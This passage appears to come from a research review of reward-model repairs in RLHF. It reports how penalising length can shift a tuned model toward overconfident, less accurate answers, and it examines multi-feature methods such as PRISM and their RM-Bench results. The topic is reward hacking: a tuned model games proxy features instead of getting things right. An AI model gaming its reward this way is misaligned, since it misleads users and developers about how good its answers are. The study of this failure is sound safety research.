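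The proof assumes that the benchmark's responses are distributed differently from the reference model's. If they came from the reference model and $\beta$ were known, a developer could use them to estimate the effects of tuning, though poorly when tuning favours responses that the reference model rarely produces. The theorem also shows only that a benchmark can miss the problem, not how often this happens. The formal definition of harmful substitution is broader than the name suggests, since it counts any change in another unwanted feature. In the proof's own example, that feature becomes less common.

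The direct evidence comes from tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, with and without a length penalty. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their pre-tuning levels, so the penalty caused the changes. It is less clear that the shift towards confidence explains the fall in accuracy, because the rise in confidence was small by comparison and some of the fall may have come from forcing the model to be brief.

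Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the models now tended to give shorter responses higher rewards, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. The researchers also reviewed 30 published repairs and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution, though this does not mean that substitution occurred in all of them. Evidence is also missing for *DynaCF* and *Patterning in Practice*, which report reward-model benchmarks but no tests of a language model tuned on the repaired reward.

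### Treating several features together

One reply is to suppress several features at once, so that the reward cannot simply move from one to the next. Ye and colleagues do this with a method called PRISM, which has no connection to the preference dataset of the same name. It measures features such as length, variety of vocabulary and sycophancy, some with simple rules and some by asking GPT-4o. If $\Delta_r$ is the chosen response's lead, the loss for a pair is

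$$-\log \sigma(\Delta_r - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2 R.$$

Here $K$ is a weighted average of kernels, one per feature. Each kernel measures how similar the two responses are in that feature, and it equals 1 when their values match and approaches 0 as they move apart. With $K$ subtracted, the model must give the preferred response a larger lead in reward when the two are alike in these features, so it has to find some other difference between them. $R$ is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each feature across a batch of responses, which penalizes the model for following any of these features.

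The first of these terms is weak in practice. Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, so the term increases the gradient by at most 5% for a pair with equal scores. The correlation penalty probably has a larger effect. That effect depends on which features are chosen, and these include GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness, which most developers would want the reward to follow.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 71.0% on RM-Bench, slightly above the best comparison model's 70.1%. Its scores barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet it got 90.6% of Easy items right and only 46.9% of Hard ones, so style still had a large effect when it compared two responses to the same prompt. As with the length correction that Lamparth and colleagues retested, a model can show almost no correlation across a whole dataset and still have a strong preference within each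 prompt. Ye and colleagues also tuned language models with their reward, and report higher win rates with responses of moderate length.

A method like this can block substitution among the features on its list, but not substitution towards unlisted features. Lamparth and colleagues accept that treating several features together can help, provided developers check the tuned model's responses. They recommend tuning with and without the repair, starting from at least two different reference models, and measuring correctness along with length, confidence and sycophancy. Ties have the advantage that they can also act on unlisted features, but only a test on the tuned model would show whether they had.

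A penalty is probably the wrong repair for the clinic's exact figures, since it could teach the assistant to say "a few days" when the patient needs to hear "two days". Counterfactual pairs suit this case better, because both answers give a number and only one is right.
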